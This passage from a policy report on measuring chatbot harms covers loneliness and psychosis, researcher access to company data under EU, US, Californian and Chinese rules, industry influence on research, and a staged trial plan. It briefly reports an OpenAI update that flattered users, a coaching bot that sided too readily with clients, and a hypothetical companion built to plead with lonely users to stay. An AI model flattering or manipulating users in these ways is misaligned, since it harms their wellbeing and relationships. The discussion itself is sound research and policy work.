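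Participants in the MHRA's research wanted a single place for good and bad feedback and suggested that apps check in with users from time to time and report serious problems to the Yellow Card scheme. Users then wouldn't need to know the scheme exists. But their reports would reach the regulator through the company, so they would still need a way to report directly.

### Whether the warning can come in time

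Harm has to occur before anyone can report it, so these methods can't protect a product's first users. Published studies have also been too slow to protect most later users. The Danish records ended in June 2025, and the team posted its results that November, three months after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Such results can still improve the next release, for instance by giving developers new conversations to test it on.

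Reports could arrive early enough to affect a staged release if the company has many users and waits for reports before expanding the release. Suppose a new feature causes a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000 within three months, and one episode in a hundred leads to a report. About 3 million people would have to use the feature, and 300 would have episodes, to produce three reports, which is about the fewest that anyone would notice. Three million is 0.25% of the 1.2 billion people who now use OpenAI's products each week, so a company of that size could still protect almost all its users by stopping the release. If one episode in ten led to a report, 300,000 users and 30 episodes would be enough. A start-up with 50,000 users would probably receive no reports.

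A two-week rollout would be over before most of those reports came in. The girl in London had been exchanging messages with the chatbot for three months before she reached hospital.

Random assignment would also solve much of the problem of publicity and missing user counts. Suppose a company gives the feature to 3 million randomly chosen users, follows another 3 million who don't have it, and records on every report whether the user had the feature. A newspaper story should prompt both groups to report more, and both will leave most cases unreported. If 24 reports of psychosis came from users with the feature and 10 from the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the company would have good reason to pause the rollout while doctors examined the cases.

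## Access to company data and legal duties to produce evidence

The comparison in the example, 24 reports of psychosis against 10, requires knowing which users had the new feature, and only the company knows that. Outside researchers can ask people how lonely they are or search hospital notes, but they usually have to guess which version of a product those people used.

### What outsiders cannot see

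Guessing which users had a chatbot feature makes its effects harder to detect. Suppose a company releases a new voice over several weeks, and researchers have to infer from dates who had it. If 30% of their "new voice" group still had the old voice, and 30% of their comparison group already had the new one, a real effect of 0.10 SD would look like 0.04 SD (0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10). They would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it instead of 1,570. A list of account codes and the dates each account got the new voice would solve the problem without revealing any conversations.

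Companies often change a model without changing its name, so asking users which version they used doesn't help much. For example, users saw the same name, GPT-4o, for both the March and April 2025 versions.

Outsiders also lack the conversations themselves and reliable records of how long and how late at night people use a chatbot. The results of companies' internal experiments are perhaps the most valuable missing data, because companies assign users to these experiments at random. The public learned about the A/B test of OpenAI's flattering update only because the update failed so visibly. If a test shows that a version keeps people up until 3 a.m. but nobody complains, the company will probably not disclose the result.

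A company's records don't cover users' friendships or health, so the most informative studies would link those records to surveys or medical notes about the same people, with their consent.

### Five routes to the data

| Route | What it reveals | Who can refuse | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study with a company | Versions, time of use and logs, sometimes with random assignment | The company and the participants | Low if researchers see only scores and totals |
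| Chats donated by users | Both sides of past conversations | Each user | High, including for people the user wrote about |
| Browser extension | Use in that browser from the day of installation | Each user, and the company may try to block it | Low if it records only times, high if it records text |
| Secure research room | Whatever the company puts into it | The company, unless a law requires access | Fairly low, because researchers take away only totals |
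| Legal compulsion | Documents, data and tests that already exist | Nobody outright, but companies can contest it | Variable, and users may have no say |

Of these routes, only a joint study can randomly assign people to different versions of the actual product, which was the main advantage of the trial by MIT and OpenAI. But the company can decline to take part, and presumably will do so most often when it expects unfavorable results.

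Users can donate their chats to researchers, because European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their own data. The Stanford-led team that studied delusions got its chat logs from users and their families. But donors are self-selected, and someone who spent six months in a romance with a chatbot may not want a stranger to read about it. Donated chats may also include private information about people who haven't consented, such as a husband whose drinking a user described to Replika.

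A browser extension can be much less intrusive. The one in the Stanford-led withdrawal trial mainly blocked AI sites, and a similar one could record minutes of use without saving any text. It would miss phone apps, though, which is a serious gap for companion chatbots. Companies can also object, as Facebook did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw.

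In a secure research room, researchers analyse data on a protected computer system and can take out only results that someone has checked for privacy. In England's medical version, OpenSAFELY, researchers write programs that run on GP records without seeing any individual's record. A chatbot company could let researchers run a classifier on conversations in the same way, but they would still depend on the company to supply the right data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had prepared for academics left out about half of its American users, after an Italian researcher noticed that the numbers didn't match.

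Courts can obtain far more company data than researchers can. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, although the company objected that this would invade users' privacy. The users had no choice about whether their conversations were included. No study of chatbots and loneliness conducted outside a company has had data on that scale.

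### The EU's access rules

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers probably the strongest legal right to company data anywhere. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Article 40 sets out the right, and a delegated act, a more detailed regulation that took effect in October 2025, sets out the procedure:

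1. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. For OpenAI this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, name their funders, keep the data secure, show that they need it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request that specifies the data, the deadline and the form of access, which may be a secure research room.
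3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to suggest an alternative.
4. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the company's objection. The two sides can try mediation if they still disagree.

Companies must also publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. The preamble to the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, including results from pre-release A/B tests of features, which are otherwise the hardest data to get. But researchers can't use Article 40 to make a company run a test or add a question about loneliness to one. An application could also take five months, and by then a feature released in two weeks would have reached everyone.

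ChatGPT is now covered, at least in part. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, which Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, describes as a first for an AI chatbot. The extra duties start in January 2027.

The difficulty is that ChatGPT's designation rests on its 159.1 million users of web search in the EU, who are only some of its users there (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because people can also chat with the model without searching the web. Someone who asks for a restaurant in Lyon is probably using the search engine, but someone who spends the evening talking about her divorce may not be, and her conversation matters far more for research on social effects.

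Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but they expect the answer to emerge only as the Commission supervises the company. If the argument succeeds, loneliness research should qualify for access, because the risks in the DSA include serious harm to mental well-being. As a partial precedent, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access as a vetted researcher to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

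A separate part of Article 40 lets a wider group of researchers, including some at charities, collect data that is already public. This helps them study posts on X but is nearly useless for studying private chats. Even public data can be hard to get. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

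The DSA also requires a designated company to assess its risks every year and before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An affectionate new voice for ChatGPT might well count as such a function. But the company writes the assessment itself, does not have to run a trial, and can remove confidential information from the version it later publishes.

Replika and Character.AI are outside these rules unless they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates them. A designated platform's risk assessment may cover chatbots built into the platform, such as My AI in Snapchat.

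### How companies shape research on their products

Access to company data doesn't guarantee that research is independent. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies already distort what scientists know about their products, mostly without fraud.

The simplest way for a company to withhold evidence is to keep unwelcome research private. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents supporting their allegation that the company had hidden research about risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on those children. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

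A company can also publish selectively. Meta has published work suggesting that Facebook helps people through grief, improves well-being and reduces inequality. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that all of this may be true, but outsiders can't tell how many less flattering results went unpublished.

Funding can have a similar effect even when everybody is honest. Suppose ten teams study companion chatbots, and a company funds the three that prefer four-week trials and broad loneliness scales, on which scores rarely change much in a month. Those three teams will publish more, win more jobs and train more students. After a few years the typical study will use methods that tend to find no effect, although no researcher has changed a method to please anyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection.

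The evidence that companies routinely find harm and hide it is weaker. It comes largely from leaks, which show that this has happened but can't establish how often, because employees are more likely to leak damaging documents than ordinary ones.

Meta's studies of the 2020 American election, which included the large trial of leaving Facebook and Instagram, had safeguards against such influence. The academics took no money from Meta, published their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. However, Meta paid for the research and its employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project from outside, judged the research trustworthy but wrote in *Science* in 2023 that its independence was "by permission" and that it shouldn't be a model for future collaborations.

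One dispute is about the threshold for statistical significance. Among people who left Facebook, the trial found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. The p-value rose to 0.076 after the team corrected for the many outcomes it had tested, so the team didn't count the result as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta had used a much looser threshold, 0.1, in an earlier study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. The corrected result would have been significant at that threshold.

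The inconsistency is real, but it is weak evidence that Meta influenced the election studies. Trials with so many outcomes normally correct for them, the correction makes benefits as well as harms harder to find, and the paper reported both figures. In chatbot research, a company shouldn't be able to choose a strict threshold for harm and a loose one for benefit, and anyone reading a set of company studies should check whether it did.

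The other dispute is closer to the problem of unknown versions. One of the election experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with a feed in date order. In 2024 a team led by Chhandak Bagchi at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported that Meta had made emergency changes around the election that reduced the share of untrustworthy news in the usual feed. The experiment may therefore have made Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was in normal times. The original researchers defended their results, which may be sound for those weeks. A chatbot trial could go wrong in the same way if the company quietly made its standard version less flattering to users during the trial.

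Company employees also co-wrote several chatbot studies, including the trial by MIT and OpenAI and the assessment of the therapy chatbot Ash. Readers can't tell from a list of names whether the company influenced the questions or the wording. They learn more from knowing who could see the data, who could stop publication, and whether the researchers followed their published plan. A company can also fund a study without controlling any of it, as OpenAI did in the withdrawal trial.

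Researchers who build their own chatbots, as the British team did with Llama, avoid company involvement but lose some realism. Participants in that trial weren't using a product they had chosen and already had a history with.

### The companies' case

Companies have good reasons to be careful about sharing users' conversations. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic whose personality quiz collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz. Chat logs are often more intimate than that data, and removing names doesn't hide a person who describes her job, town and illness.

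Privacy is a strong argument against handing over raw logs, but it hardly applies to release dates, average hours of use or the overall results of an A/B test. Companies have also applied the argument too broadly. Facebook defended its action against New York University researchers by citing a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but an FTC official said publicly that the order didn't require that action.

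Trade secrets are a narrower concern. A list of unreleased features or the hidden instructions behind a popular character could be valuable to a competitor. Researchers seldom need either, and a secure room or a delay before publication would usually be enough protection.

The argument academics are most likely to underrate is that employees have practical knowledge of the data. Researchers who never talk to the engineers will make mistakes, because employees know, for example, that a sudden drop in use came from a logging fault, or that the phone app was updated a week after the website. Even a "session" is ambiguous, because one company may start counting a new one after ten idle minutes and another after an hour.

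Companies can also argue that disclosure discourages research. If plaintiffs can use an internal study in court, a company is safest not doing the study. This is a good reason to be wary of laws that only require companies to disclose what they know, since a company that studies its product has more to hand over than one that doesn't. But it is a weak argument for secrecy, because lawmakers could remove the advantage of avoiding research by requiring every large company to run certain tests.

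### What governments require so far

As of December 2026, none of the main measures explicitly requires a company to find out before launch whether its chatbot makes people lonelier.

| Measure | Evidence before launch | Evidence after launch |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | A risk assessment, for some new functions | Data for approved researchers |
| EU AI Act | Tests of the most powerful models, but not for loneliness | Reports of deaths and serious harm to health |
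| FTC orders, September 2025 | Only tests that companies had already run | Only research that companies already had |
| California's SB 243 | None | Yearly counts of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | No trial of social effects | Risk assessments and audits on child safety |
| China's rules on human-like AI | An assessment of safeguards | A further assessment once a service is large enough |
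| FDA advisory meeting, November 2025 | None | None |
| SAFE BOTS Act, a bill in the US Congress | None | A four-year study of minors |

#### The FTC's orders

In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to demand information from seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an AI companion broadly enough to include chatbots that give emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. Each company had 45 days to answer.

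The FTC's questions are very good. For the first version of each product and every important update, the company has to describe how it looked for negative effects before release, which measures and thresholds it used, and which remedies it rejected and why, and give the job title of whoever approved the release. It has to give the same kind of account of its monitoring after release. It also has to produce its research on harm and on what keeps people chatting, including A/B tests. The FTC also wants the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of daily minutes of use for each month and age group. The heaviest 5% of users exceed the 95th percentile, so that figure would reveal heavy use even if the average were modest.

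However, the order can't create evidence, so a company that never asked its users about loneliness can truthfully answer that it has no results. That answer would still be useful, and the FTC could publish how many companies had never checked. But the FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously, so outside researchers won't get the A/B tests themselves.

The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. Its last big study of this kind began with orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) describes a separate investigation, but documents from such investigations usually stay confidential unless the agency brings a case.

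#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their procedures and the number of times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the figures.

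The law limits the reports to those items, so they won't include the number of users. A rise in referrals will therefore be as hard to interpret as a rise in incident reports, and it could even come from showing the same people the same notice repeatedly. Including the number of monthly users would have made the figures far more useful.

Stronger evidence requirements have tended to disappear from California's bills in the legislature. An earlier version of SB 243 required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis, which also records opposition from an industry coalition. AB 1064 at first went much further, with impact assessments before and after release for high-risk children's products, third-party audits and an incident reporting system, according to a California Assembly analysis. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) shows that senators then narrowed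 the bill to a ban on chatbots likely to do certain kinds of harm to children, and the governor vetoed it.

SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support, brought back audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. GovBuddy's summary *SB 1119*, last checked five days after the signing, also lists a yearly assessment of risks to children, a confidential independent audit and, from 2028, an annual public report by the attorney general.

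These audits check whether an operator follows the law, so an operator could pass even if its teenage users were seeing less and less of their friends. One version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, also gave qualified researchers access to anonymised and aggregated audit data, though that provision may not have survived. The time limits could be more informative than the audits, because researchers could compare users on either side of their eighteenth birthday, as they could have done with Character.AI's ban.

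Other states may add their own rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork would make compliance harder while doing little to protect children. Ambrose works for a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, but the worry is reasonable for reporting requirements, because nobody could add up the results if ten states each defined a crisis referral differently.

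#### China

China comes closest to requiring evidence before launch. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and services that answer factual questions are exempt, so it is unclear how the rules apply to an assistant that people also confide in.

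According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launching the service or adding companion or emotional interaction features to an existing one, after major changes in technology, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) lists the same triggers.

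The lower threshold comes early enough that a provider that looked for cases of a rare harm could find some while the product was still small. A harm that affected one user in 10,000 would have affected about ten people by the time a service had 100,000 users. The rules also prohibit providers from damaging users' real relationships or designing a service as a replacement for social contact. They are unusual in explicitly covering the harm that this kind of research studies.

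But the required assessment doesn't measure that harm. It covers safeguards, training data, emergency procedures, complaints, protection of minors and the elderly, and the number, ages and hours of users. A provider could complete it without asking users about their friendships. The reports go to the regulator, which reviews them once a year, and there is no sign that independent researchers will see them. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a large company. The power to suspend a service matters more, and so does the requirement that app stores check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

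#### Incidents, advice and a bill

Under the EU AI Act, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system led to, even indirectly. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could qualify if the company heard about it and accepted the connection, but loneliness wouldn't. These companies also have to test their models for large-scale dangers, but the official code of practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act has a similar reporting duty for high-risk systems, but most companion chatbots don't fall into that category.

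The FDA's advisers gave their views on therapy chatbots at a November 2025 meeting, but those views are not binding, so the meeting created no duty to produce evidence. Even if the agency adopts them, they won't cover companion chatbots sold for entertainment.

The SAFE BOTS Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in December 2025, would direct the National Institutes of Health to spend four years studying how chatbots affect the mental health of minors. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Four years is long enough to see friendships change, but the study would be much more useful if companies had to tell researchers which chatbot version each consenting participant was using and when that version changed.

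## A worked study plan from first testers to general release

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant with 50 million weekly users and wants to add a voice companion for adults. The companion would speak affectionately, remember past conversations and ask how the user's day went. The company and the plan are invented to show how the different kinds of study could fit together. The company pays for the studies and supplies the data, while a university team analyses the results and can publish whatever it finds.

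| Stage | Main question | People and length | What the team measures | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated users | Does the companion give dangerous replies? | 600 spoken conversations with simulated users in crisis; 4 weeks in all | Replies, graded by software and clinicians | Any reply that encourages self-harm |
| 2. Supervised adults | Does anyone react badly, and do the safeguards work? | 100 adults, half of them lonely; 4 weeks of use each | Distress, sleep, hours of use, adverse events | One serious event that might involve the companion |
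| 3. Registered trial | Does the companion make its users lonelier? | 4,650 adults in three groups; 12 weeks | Loneliness first, then contact with others, dependence, depression, adverse events | Clear harm at week 4 or 8, or a monitoring board's decision |
| 4. Release by town | Does it affect people close to users? | 80 towns in random order; 6 months | Loneliness of users and of one person close to each | As in stage 3 |
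| 5. General release with a holdout | Does harm build up over a year? | About 5 million people who ask for it, of whom a random 10% wait; 1 year | The same, plus volunteers' hospital records | A clear rise in loneliness or emergencies |

### From simulated users to a hundred people

If none of the 600 simulated conversations in stage 1 contains a reply that encourages self-harm, the team can rule out a rate above about 0.5%, though only for users like the simulated ones. Belli and colleagues deliberately limited their test, VERA-MH, to suicide risk, so the team would also need simulated users who are becoming deluded or who are cancelling plans with friends to stay in and talk to the chatbot.

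The American company Grow Therapy followed a similar order when testing an AI coach for therapy clients to use between sessions. It started with simulated clients. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one who asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra medication. Therapists tried the coach next, followed by some clients. Clinicians who later read real conversations still found that the coach sided too readily with clients in disputes with other people. A companion chatbot with that fault could damage users' friendships even if it passed every test of how it responds to suicidal users.

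A good model for stage 2 is a Boston clinic's study of AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE before an urgent appointment while a doctor watched by video link. The doctor could interrupt for any of four reasons fixed in advance: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, a risk of medical harm, or the patient's request to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment as planned and checked the transcripts.

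No doctor had to stop a conversation, though the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as 3%. Each patient had only one conversation, and the study excluded mental health complaints, so its procedure is more useful here than its result.

In stage 2, a clinician would watch each person's first conversation with the companion, phone them weekly, and read any conversation that software flagged, because no clinician could watch someone's conversations every night for a month. The first ten people would finish their four weeks before the other ninety began. If none of the 100 had a serious event, the team could rule out only a rate above 3%, and a rate of 3% would still be far too high for a product with millions of users.

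Scult and colleagues warn that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare faults for more than half an hour, so reading everything isn't reliable either. Back, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, plan a better check for a Korean trial of a voice coach for anxious athletes. A clinician will read a random 10% of sessions, plus every session in the week before a serious alert, to find what the software missed.

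False alarms should be manageable at this size. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours without needing to contact anyone. At the same rate, 8 people would trigger an alert in stage 2 and about 370 in stage 3.

Deciding whom to admit is harder, because excluding the people most at risk protects them during the study but leaves them to try the product later without supervision. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that five had excluded people with suicidal thoughts. The plan excludes anyone in immediate danger but includes people with past depression. People who have had psychosis could join a small separate group if their own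 psychiatrists agreed to monitor them.

### The launch rule

In stage 3, the team randomly assigns people to the affectionate companion, a companion with a neutral manner, or the current assistant. An ordinary trial would test whether loneliness differed between the groups. A result of no significant difference could mean that the companion is harmless or that the trial was too small to detect a difference.

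In a non-inferiority test, the team starts by assuming that the companion increases loneliness by at least a set amount, called the margin. The company may release the companion only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the same test for showing that a drug doesn't increase a risk unacceptably.

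The team publishes its rule before the trial. The company may release the affectionate companion if the upper 95% confidence limit for the increase in loneliness at week 12, compared with the current assistant, is below 0.10 SD. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,240

The 1.645 gives a companion that really increases loneliness by 0.10 SD at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 gives a companion with no effect an 80% chance of passing. If 20% of people drop out, the team has to enrol 1,550 per group, or 4,650 in all.

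With 1,240 people per group, the upper limit is 1.645 × √(2/1,240), or 0.066 SD, above the estimate. The estimate therefore has to be below 0.034 SD:

| Estimated increase in loneliness | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD | 0.086 SD | The companion passes |
| 0.05 SD | 0.116 SD | It fails, though the trial hasn't shown that it does harm |
| 0.08 SD | 0.146 SD | It fails, and the trial is good evidence of harm |

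A company may find the middle row unfair, since one in five harmless companions would fail. If the study also measures loneliness beforehand and adjusts for it, and those scores correlate at 0.7 with later ones, a harmless companion would have about a 97% chance of passing with the same number of people. The European draft's preferred limit on the chance of wrongly passing a product is stricter, at 2.5%, and would require about 1,570 people per group without that adjustment.

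A carelessly run trial is easier to pass. Suppose the companion makes people who use it 0.12 SD lonelier, but a third of those given it never talk to it. The average increase falls to 0.08 SD, and the chance of passing rises from about 2% to 13%. In an ordinary trial, the company has a reason to avoid carelessness because it tends to hide a product's benefits, but here it hides harm. The team should therefore set a minimum level of use in advance and call the trial inconclusive if participants fall short of it.

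### Choosing the margin

The European draft says a safety margin should reflect how much extra risk is acceptable, and warns against choosing a margin merely because a trial of feasible size could meet it. An increase of 0.10 SD would make about 14 more people per thousand severely lonely, or 70,000 of the companion's 5 million users. That increase is about as large as the benefit of two weeks without AI in the Stanford-led withdrawal trial, so it is hard to call negligible. A margin of 0.05 SD would halve the possible harm but require about 4,950 people per group.

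Drug regulators have used a looser margin before approval and a tighter one afterwards. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart attacks, strokes and similar events before approval. If they couldn't yet rule out a 30% increase, they generally had to do so in a trial after approval. The FDA added that an estimated increase of 50% would not be reassuring, even if the data ruled out an 80% increase.

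The plan copies this approach, with a margin of 0.10 SD before stage 4 and 0.05 SD at the end of the holdout year. A very large trial can produce clear evidence of a harmful increase smaller than the margin, which would still be a reason to change the companion.

The FDA says its 2020 draft moved away from a single margin, so it no longer asked every company to rule out the same degree of heart risk. RAPS reports that the draft instead set minimum amounts of exposure, including 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two. Adding a similar minimum for companions would be useful because it would prevent a company from passing on twelve weeks of data alone. The margin would still be needed, since knowing that 1,500 people used a companion for a year doesn't show whether they became lonelier.

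### Why early looks need a stricter threshold

The team also checks for harm at weeks 4 and 8. If it used the usual 5% threshold at all three checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 11%, because each check could produce one.

One solution, the Haybittle–Peto rule, is to stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001, which leaves the final test almost unchanged. *Effectiveness and acceptability of two insertable device models*, a protocol for a trial of devices for women with obstetric fistula, uses this threshold. With 1,240 people per group, the trial would stop early only if loneliness increased by at least about 0.13 SD. The companion can pass only at week 12, because letting it pass at any of three checks would give a harmful product three chances to pass.

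The drawback is that a companion that makes people 0.10 SD lonelier would usually stay in use until the end of the trial. That seems tolerable for a mild harm over twelve weeks, but the trial team should respond to a suicide attempt without waiting for a statistical test.

### Towns, and then a year of waiting

The registered trial can't show what happens to a user's husband or best friend. Stage 4 therefore randomly assigns eighty towns to two groups of forty, and one group gets the companion six months before the other. Before anyone has it, the team recruits 200 people in each town who already talk to the assistant by voice, and asks each to name someone close to them who might also take part. After accounting for similarities between people in the same town, 31 towns per group would be enough for the 0.10 SD margin. The other nine in each group allow for dropout.

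A clean result would rule out an average increase of 0.10 SD among likely users and, separately, among the people close to them. But if only half of the likely users took up the companion, an average increase of 0.10 SD could mean an increase of 0.20 SD among those who did.

The team can also watch for worrying habits. In *Effectiveness and Feasibility of Self-Monitoring for Weight Management*, a trial of digital weight tracking for people with mental disorders, staff check on participants who weigh themselves more than three times a day or suddenly disengage after heavy use. For the companion, a similar warning sign might be talking until 3 a.m. several nights in a row.

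At general release, a random 10% of the people who ask for the companion wait a year. Randomising only those who ask avoids filling both groups with people who would never have used it. Surveys of about 5,000 people per group could rule out an increase of 0.05 SD over the year. Some of those waiting will sign up for a rival's companion, which would make harm harder to detect.

The 500,000 people waiting would be enough to detect a doubling of fairly rare emergencies, if the team knew who had been in hospital. If only 5% of each group let researchers see their medical records, the team could detect a doubling from about 1 to 2 emergencies per 1,000 people, but probably not a doubling of anything much rarer.

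### Recording harm and deciding when to stop

Most chatbot studies have recorded harm poorly. Only 2 of the 21 that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. Trials of older digital treatments weren't much better. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that only 6 of 23 trials reported adverse events in their main results papers.

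*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) notes that estimates of how often human therapy leads to adverse events range from 3% to over 50%, depending on what researchers count and how they ask. A company could therefore make its companion look safe by waiting for complaints instead of asking users about harm.

The plan lists in advance the events to track: suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, new delusions, several nights without sleep, and the end of a close relationship. The team asks everyone about them every two weeks, including people without the companion, since some of these events will happen anyway. As the FDA recommended for heart attacks in diabetes trials, an independent committee classifies serious events without knowing which group the person was in. The team records the chatbot's errors separately, because a bad reply doesn't always cause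 harm, and people may come to harm even after months of replies that looked harmless.

Stopping rules have to suit the size of the study. Back and colleagues will suspend their trial of 86 athletes if certain events occur, including a suicide attempt. The plan has a similar rule for stage 2, where an unrelated emergency is unlikely. But if 1 person in 1,000 has a mental health emergency each year regardless of the chatbot, we would expect about one emergency among the 4,650 people in stage 3 over twelve weeks. An automatic stop would then halt about two in three trials of this size because of emergencies the chatbot didn't cause.

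In the larger stages, an independent monitoring board therefore has to judge individual cases. The board sees the results by group during the trial. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes such a board for a series of trials of the Wysa chatbot. It has three members with no ties to the funder or the researchers, and it meets before each trial starts.

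Back and colleagues decided against a board because their trial is small, short and non-invasive, and their university's ethics committee will review every safety event. That is reasonable for a trial of 86 athletes, but it would be a bad precedent for a company with millions of users waiting, because every week's pause would cost it money. The plan's board publishes its recommendations so the company can't quietly ignore them.

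Proper oversight is expensive. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, describes a safety committee chaired by an outside physician and supported by staff who had to report serious events within 24 hours. Darcy warns that companies may be tempted to act as if the rules didn't apply to them when such systems are too slow and costly.

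Darcy also reports that Woebot detected no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users. In a group that large, some people must have gone into hospital for reasons unrelated to Woebot, and those hospital stays would count as adverse events too. Woebot probably detected none because a company learns so little about its users' lives, even with a conscientious committee.

### Consent, minors and the cost of waiting

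A trial that gives people a product to test whether it causes a suspected harm needs an ethical justification. The usual one is that nobody knows whether the product is harmful, and that the trial exposes about 3,100 people to a companion instead of millions. The company can't also argue that it would release the product anyway, since that is its own choice. The usual justification wouldn't cover a version designed to plead with lonely people to stay, because there is no good reason to want such a product.

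Study participants can have protections that ordinary users lack. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which participants used only for technical problems, and at the end of the study gave them information about relationships with AI. In this plan, participants also learn at the start when they will lose the companion, and can wind down their use over two weeks.

A study published in 2014 by researchers at Facebook and Cornell University shows how not to handle consent. To test whether emotions spread online, the researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 users saw for a week. The effects on what users wrote were tiny, but many people were furious that nobody had asked them. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern. Still, it would hardly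 have been more ethical for Facebook to change everyone's feed without asking and without studying the effects.

The plan requires explicit consent for stages 2 and 3, for all surveys, and for access to medical records. A clear public notice seems enough for the order of release in stages 4 and 5, because companies stagger releases anyway and nobody has a right to a new feature on the first day. The information sheet would tell people that the study concerns mood and relationships, but not which version the researchers worry about.

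Minors would not take part until the adult trial had finished. A supervised study of 16- and 17-year-olds could follow, with their agreement and their parents'. Requiring parents' agreement would exclude teenagers who hide their chatbot use from them, and these may be the most important teenagers to study. Minors could still use the product while excluded from the research, so the company would have to look for teenagers using adult accounts.

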